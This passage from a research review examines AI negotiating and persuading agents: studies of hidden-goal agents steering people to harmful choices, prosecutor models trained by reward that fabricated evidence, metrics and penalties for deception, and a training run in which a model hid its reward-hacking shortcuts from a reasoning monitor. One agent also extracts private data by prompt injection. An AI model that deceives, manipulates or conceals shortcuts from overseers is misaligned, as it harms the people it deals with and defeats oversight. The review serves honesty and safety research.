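Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested 233 people on hypothetical decisions, either about money or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three agents. The first agent tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a set of psychological tactics. The table gives the share of decisions in which people switched.

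| Agent | Money: to a harmful option | Money: to the best option | Emotional: to a harmful option | Emotional: to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the money column, but the gap between the agents is large either way.

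The psychological tactics didn't increase harmful choices, and they may have made the agent's hidden motive easier to spot. In the financial decisions, 29% of people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% for the agent with only a hidden goal. Even so, 79% of the first group and 87% of the second found their agent helpful.

Participants did not risk their own money, and the agents presented themselves as assistants. People may be more careful with an agent they know is a seller. No agent in the experiment argued openly for a harmful option, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from hiding the goal. Sabour and colleagues link harmful financial choices to low self-esteem, unemployment and trust in AI, but only the link to low self-esteem is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

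Google DeepMind ran much larger experiments, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm undermines a person's ability to reason, while outcome harm leaves them with a belief or decision against their interests. By the paper's definition, manipulation always causes process harm but doesn't always cause outcome harm.

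In each experiment, Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds or one of two dietary supplements. Some participants talked to a version told to use manipulative techniques, and others to a version that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent information. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

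A judge model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model that had a hidden goal but no such instruction. In the policy experiments, both models changed more beliefs than the cards did, but the extra manipulation had no significant effect on outcomes. In finance and health, explicit instructions to manipulate helped on some measures.

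Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while speaking ill of other people or groups and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations. For example, a model may appeal to fear when a person is already resisting, which would make such appeals look less effective than they are.

Akbulut and colleagues counted every change of mind, including those that followed good arguments, so their results don't show how often manipulation succeeded. Effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

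Both studies suggest that when an agent has a hidden goal, recognizable manipulative tactics add less to its influence than one might expect. Filtering out those tactics may therefore leave much of its influence in place.

### A model that manipulates in one task may not in another

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) compared six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks. They varied the instructions, the incentive to manipulate and how much manipulation would help. Across the first five tasks, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one task was almost useless for predicting its rank in another. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales.

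With six models, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so moderate correlations between particular tasks remain possible. The tasks also measured different things. In bargaining, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to the values they stated, and manipulation meant overstating one's value by more than 10%. In sales, it meant giving false or misleading answers to questions about a product. A model that overstates its value won't necessarily lie about a product defect, as GPT-5.5's contrasting results in the previous section suggest.

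In the bargaining task, the penalty for overstating had the largest effect, about twice that of the instructions. In the sales task, product quality mattered most, because honest answers about a defective product ruin the sale. A developer who tests a sales agent only on good products would therefore learn little about how it sells defective ones.

### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulation in Article 5. The bans took effect in February 2025. One applies to techniques that act below a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It has three further conditions:

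- The system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The other ban applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, the system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

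Before the Act's adoption, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argued that a test of intent would separate systematic manipulation from accidents. The final text refers to an aim or an effect, so regulators don't always have to prove intent. But they must show that the manipulation caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Leading someone to pay an extra $140 for a helmet would rarely qualify, while leading them to take a loan they cannot repay might. The Act's preamble adds that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

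Consumer law may cover the helmet sale better. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a presentation whose facts are all correct can still be misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect their decision. But the directive does not protect companies that bargain with each other.

Enforcement is difficult when every customer has a different conversation. Carroll and colleagues cite a legal argument that the usual test, based on how a reasonable person would react, works poorly for messages aimed at one individual. Evidence is also hard to find. If an agent manipulates only the most susceptible 2% of customers, an inspector who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no manipulation.

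The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is for companies that make the underlying models. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. The concern is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories must also reduce this risk, but the code doesn't prohibit particular sales tactics.

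### What developers' frameworks cover

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google then requires a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It has also set a lower threshold for some other risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

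OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, tracked three kinds of dangerous capability, and persuasion wasn't one of them. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by setting rules for its models' behavior in its Model Spec, restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe said OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk (Fortune, 2025).

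OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and EU requirements, covers harmful manipulation, focusing on influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. It sets no capability levels for manipulation, and OpenAI says that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

A good argument for monitoring is that the damage from an influence campaign depends on how many people it reaches, which a test of the model can't measure. But monitoring could miss an agent that behaves badly with only a few people. Akbulut and colleagues show that some testing before release is possible, though their results suggest a company would need to test each important use and country separately.

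### Rules for a hard bargainer

Suppose a company uses the trained buyer that bluffed about its $30 limit to bargain with shops, and breaks no contract or consumer law.

| Rule | What it addresses | Does it restrict this buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Manipulation with actual or likely significant harm | No, since the seller still profits |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale or high-stakes manipulation | No, but the maker of the underlying model may have to assess its ability to manipulate |
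| Google's threshold | Severe harm through misuse of Google's models | No |
| OpenAI's 2026 framework | Severe harm from OpenAI's models, such as election interference | No |

The two company frameworks wouldn't apply in any case, because the buyer is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Most of the negotiators trained in the experiments above also started from models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

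Anthropic was consulting law firms on how an agent could bargain loyally for a client without treating the other side unfairly, according to an October 2026 *Financial Times* report summarized in Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026). The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* already forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side, but under a comment on the rules, claims about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

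Another summary of the report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), says that Anthropic was studying norms for negotiations between models. The open questions included how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of its counterpart. The company had also explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. These details come from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment.

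In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, Claude agents traded real items on behalf of employees in four parallel markets. One employee asked for an agent that would bargain like an exasperated, down-on-his-luck cowboy who would be much happier with the item, and Claude agreed enthusiastically. Colleagues would probably see this as a joke, but a stranger might believe a similar story of hardship. An agent that follows its client's instructions on style therefore needs limits on which appeals it may use.

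In a later Anthropic experiment, according to 凤凰网, agents traded books on behalf of employees. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, while some cooperative agents accepted books their users wanted less so that everyone would get one. That may be fair to the group, but a user who expected the agent to put their interests first could reasonably object.

The same article describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents. In one, an agent tried to extract private information by prompt injection, writing text that the other model would mistake for an instruction. This exploits a weakness in the model's judgement, but it harms the person the model represents. Article 5 is about distorting people's behaviour, so it is unclear how it would apply when the target is someone's agent.

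## Can an agent be trained to be both effective and honest?

A trainer can reward a negotiator for honesty, but needs a way to measure it first. Counting false statements isn't enough, because a seller can mislead a buyer with true ones. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues instead score how misleading a conversation is by what the listener believes at the end, and train a seller to lower that score. The seller became much less misleading by this measure, but it's hard to tell from the results how much its sales suffered. A later experiment with a simulated jury gives a better idea of how much effectiveness an agent loses when it is trained to be honest.

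### What the buyer ends up believing

The measure, belief misalignment, needs a list of statements, each true (1) or false (0). A language model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes about each one. The listener's distance from the truth is the number of statements they are wrong about.

belief misalignment = (distance after − distance before) ÷ number of messages the speaker sent

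Suppose a house has a garage but no backyard, and is on a noisy street. The seller sends two messages, one about the garage and one about "peaceful evenings outdoors".

| Feature | Truth | Buyer's belief before | Buyer's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet street | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backyard | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from the truth | | 1 | 2 |

The score is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the seller had used the two messages to state all three facts correctly, the score would have been (0 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.5.

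This can detect deception that contains no lie. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a laptop with a touchscreen, and the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer comes away wrongly believing that the laptop has a touchscreen, but a judge model that counts deceptive messages finds none.

The formula has gaps too, which can make it understate deception. In the example above, the truth about the garage cancelled out half of the damage, even if the buyer cares only about noise. Spreading the content of the same two messages over ten would have cut the score to 0.1. If the buyer already wrongly believes the street is quiet, the seller's silence adds nothing to the score, although sustaining a false belief is also deception.

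The paper's example of deception by omission has this last problem. A charity has not yet helped 100 children and has no dedicated team. The donor believes otherwise on both points, and the charity worker never corrects the donor. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the measure catches the omission, but the donor held both false beliefs before the conversation began, so they cannot have raised the score. It rose because the donor supposedly ended up believing that the charity had high administrative costs and no plan for a kitchen in Kenya, even though the conversation was mostly about that kitchen. This looks like a mistake by the model that estimates beliefs.

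### Five measures and sixty dialogues

The researchers compared five measures on four tasks. In these tasks, a seller persuades a buyer to come to a house showing, a nutritionist gives a patient advice about energy levels, a charity worker asks for up to $2, and two players divide the items in *Deal or No Deal*. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues, 15 from each task.

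| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages with false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth they end up | 0.788 |

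Belief misalignment agreed best with human judgments, with a correlation of 0.788, but its lead is uncertain. With 60 dialogues, the usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. Deceptive regret, which came second, gives the same deception score to a correction and a lie of the same size.

Simply telling a model to be honest had mixed effects. In the house task, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's average misalignment from 0.42 to 0.30 but raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 0.68 to 0.75. When the researchers told the Llama model to lie, its score fell to 0.47. They suggest that models may overcorrect when told to be truthful. It is also possible that the measure reflects something other than deception.

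### Training the seller

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task. They trained some versions only to imitate recorded dialogues. They trained others further, using either reinforcement learning (PPO or REINFORCE) or KTO, which learns from examples labelled as good or bad. Both scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
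|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of all dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO for low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE for low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO cut misalignment from 0.49 to 0.11, the 77.6% reduction given in the paper's abstract. Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The paper describes this as "without significant sacrifice to task performance".

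The fall of 0.13 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Scores for individual conversations vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.26 for the two task rewards, but an average over many conversations is far more precise. Even with only 100 conversations for each seller, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03, and the held-out test set had 2,400 dialogues.

Honesty may not be the cause of the lower score, though. The version trained only for task reward also scored 0.40, well below the model trained only to imitate dialogues. Every version trained further after imitation scored near 0.40, whatever its goal, so something in the later training seems to have hurt sales. Since training for sales alone didn't improve sales, we can't tell from these results how much honesty reduces them.

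The 77.6% reduction, from 0.49 to 0.11, is also hard to interpret. Raw scores on this task generally run from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescale them. If the rescaling is linear, a raw score of zero, where the buyer is no better or worse informed than before, becomes 0.67. Both scores are below that, which would mean that even the instruction-tuned seller usually left buyers closer to the truth, and that training made it more informative. This would still be an improvement, but it would be wrong to describe it as a percentage cut in "deception".

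The trained sellers never talked to a person. In both training and the tests, language models played the buyer and judged the buyer's beliefs. A seller could therefore lower its score by learning what makes the judge report accurate beliefs.

### A price on deception, or a limit

The simplest way to combine the two aims is to subtract a weighted penalty:

reward = task reward − λ × misalignment

The weight λ is the amount of task reward the trainer would give up to reduce misalignment by one unit. We can apply this formula to the average scores of three of the sellers above.

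| λ | Instruction-tuned | Filtered imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.395 | 0.345 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

PPO scores 0.12 worse than filtered imitation on task reward and 0.14 better on misalignment, so it is better overall only when λ, the weight on misalignment, is above 0.12 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.86. Below that, filtered imitation is a better choice than PPO, and it is also simpler to train. The instruction-tuned model beats filtered imitation only if λ is below about 0.04.

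The alternative is to set a limit and maximize task reward within it. With a limit of 0.30 on average misalignment, filtered imitation is the best of the three. With a limit of 0.15, only PPO qualifies. During training, the software can enforce a limit by adjusting the penalty after each batch:

new λ = λ + step size × (average misalignment − limit), but never below zero

If the limit is 0.15, the batch average is 0.25 and the step size is 1, λ goes from 0.8 to 0.9. The penalty keeps rising until the batch average falls to the limit.

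A limit is easier to explain to a regulator than a fixed penalty that trades lies off against sales. A large enough profit can also outweigh a fixed penalty. But a limit on the *average* has a similar loophole. An agent that scores 0.60 with 2% of its customers and 0.10 with the rest averages 0.11, which is under the limit, and the chatbots in the last section learned to single out a group of that size. A trainer would need separate limits for different kinds of customer, or a limit on the worst conversations.

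### Prosecutors with a fixed set of evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, define honest persuasion as a constrained optimization problem but train with a penalty. The persuader plays the prosecutor in one of 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. It receives a fixed list of evidence and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. After each turn, the juror reports a probability of conviction. Because the list is complete, a judge model can label any evidence not on it as fabricated.

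The researchers first trained two small Qwen3 models with GRPO, rewarding them almost entirely for the change in the juror's belief. With a stubborn juror, whose belief starts at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more in the house and nutrition tasks, on which they had not been trained. This is stronger evidence than the earlier sales-pitch experiment that training for results increases lies about facts.

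Fabrication was associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were honest tactics such as logical argument. The reward did not tell them apart.

Three remedies had little lasting effect on their own:

- Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced them slightly at first. After training, the model's private reasoning showed that it knew the rules, but its messages broke them anyway.
- Imitating 614 clean conversations before reinforcement learning reduced them more, but much of the benefit wore off once the reward depended only on belief.
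- Teaching the model to recognize its own fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them. It used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

The third result is a reason not to treat dishonesty as simply ignorance, although ignorance played a part. Without that extra lesson, the models became worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on, and they did even worse when asked in the role of prosecutor.

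Wei and colleagues then had the judge check each conversation for 11 forbidden tactics and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. The table shows the changes after 200 updates. All four models had the list of tactics in their prompt, and two had first imitated clean conversations written by GPT-5.4-mini.

| Model | Forbidden tactics per trial | Shift in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, penalty | −56.7% | +27.3% |
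| 8B, penalty | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4B, clean examples and penalty | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8B, clean examples and penalty | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The models became more persuasive and less dishonest, though not as persuasive as when they were trained on belief alone. That training had raised the shift in belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one.

The clean examples seem to have helped by showing the models how to persuade honestly. Examples the models had written themselves gave little advantage once training with the penalty began.

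The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as threats, more than distortive ones, such as fabrication. One reason may be that it counts each kind of tactic only once per trial, so the first fabricated claim adds 0.3 to the penalty and the next five add nothing. Penalizing every false claim would fix this, though it might also make the prosecutor say very little. The same model also plays the juror, sets the penalty and counts the tactics in the tests, so some of the improvement could come from the prosecutor learning to use tactics that model fails to detect.

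### Checking a bargainer's claims

The Old Bailey method should work for facts about goods. A trainer can give the seller a complete description of the bicycle and penalize claims that contradict or go beyond it. Fliggy's hotel negotiator already had fixed rules for prices, but not for truthfulness in general.

A false "final offer" should be even easier to catch, because the training software has each side's reservation price. If a seller with a limit of 60 claims that it can't go below 80, a program only has to find the claim and compare the two numbers. None of the bargaining experiments above added a penalty for such false claims. The price-haggling buyer would be a good test case. Instead of "I can go no higher", it could say "I'd like to pay $30", which is true and doesn't reveal its limit. If its average reward stayed near 0.766, we would know that the bluffs had contributed little.

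### Counting the counterpart's gains

Another approach is to reward the agent partly for how well the counterpart does:

reward = own gain + w × counterpart's gain

Including the other party's gain or loss in the agent's reward works better against lies about the goods than against bluffs. Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a bicycle with bad brakes that is really worth 50 to the buyer. If the seller lies about the brakes and gets 90, it gains 30 and the buyer loses 40. With a weight of w on the buyer's result, the seller's reward is 30 − 40w. This is negative when w is above 0.75, so an agent trained with a higher weight would do better to walk away.

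A seller's bluff that raises the price from 65 to 80 transfers 15 from the buyer to the seller. If the selling agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times the buyer's, the bluff adds 15 × (1 − w) to the reward, which is positive for any w below 1. When w is exactly 1, the price doesn't affect the reward, which makes the agent a poor representative for a client.

The trainer also has to use the bicycle's true value to the buyer in the reward. A buyer who hasn't yet tried the brakes may be delighted, so a satisfaction rating would reward the lie. The experiments on joint gains described earlier used rewards of this kind to study cooperation, but didn't measure lies about the goods.

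### Pressure and reputation

A penalty for felt pressure could use the extra belief question mentioned earlier, which its designers did not test. The closest test is the penalty on coercive tactics in the Old Bailey trials, which worked fairly well. But that penalty depends on a judge's reading of the prosecutor's words, and even polite words can make a person feel pressured, as when someone sends a tenth reminder. A question about pressure also wouldn't reveal convincing lies, since people in the political persuasion experiments barely noticed which persuaders were making false claims.

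Reputation could keep an agent honest without a judge, if buyers discover lies after the sale. Suppose an agent sells ten bicycles in a row, and lying about the brakes of the first one adds 0.2 to its reward. If the buyer warns the other buyers, each of the next nine sales brings 0.1 less reward. The lie then raises the agent's expected total reward only if the chance of a warning is below 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 22%. To learn this, the agent has to be trained on the total reward from all ten sales, because a separate reward for each sale would leave out the later losses.

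The repeated games described earlier tested parts of this idea, with mixed results, but none trained a seller whose lies became known to its later customers. Reputation would also do little to discourage bluffs, since a buyer rarely finds out what the seller would have accepted.

### Could a penalty teach concealment?

A penalty for deception discourages only what the judge detects, so an agent can raise its reward by deceiving less or by becoming harder to catch.

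A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed about constant in a comparable run without this pressure, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

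Google's run is only partly comparable to negotiation. The model could stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning and still take it. But a lie to a buyer has to appear in the conversation to have any effect, so a penalty on messages or on the buyer's beliefs penalizes the deception itself. Google's run was also small, was not part of any production model, and measured shortcuts rather than lies to another party.

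A negotiator can still deceive by hinting at something false instead of stating it, much as the travel-booking chatbot in the last section did. Belief misalignment should catch some of these hints, but only those about the facts on its list. For example, if the list covers only the garage, the street and the backyard, a seller isn't penalized for misleading buyers about the roof.

The Google case applies more directly to an agent's private scratchpad. The Old Bailey prosecutors' reasoning showed that they knew the rules they were breaking, which is useful to anyone checking them. Penalizing that reasoning could remove this evidence without changing the behaviour. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* recommends putting as little pressure on reasoning as possible. It describes reinforcement learning that scores only the model's actions, because scoring its reasoning might teach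 it to trick the grader. For a negotiator, that means applying penalties only to the messages the counterpart reads, not to the scratchpad. The trainer can then test the agent on facts that the penalty never covered, such as the roof, using a judge that took no part in training.
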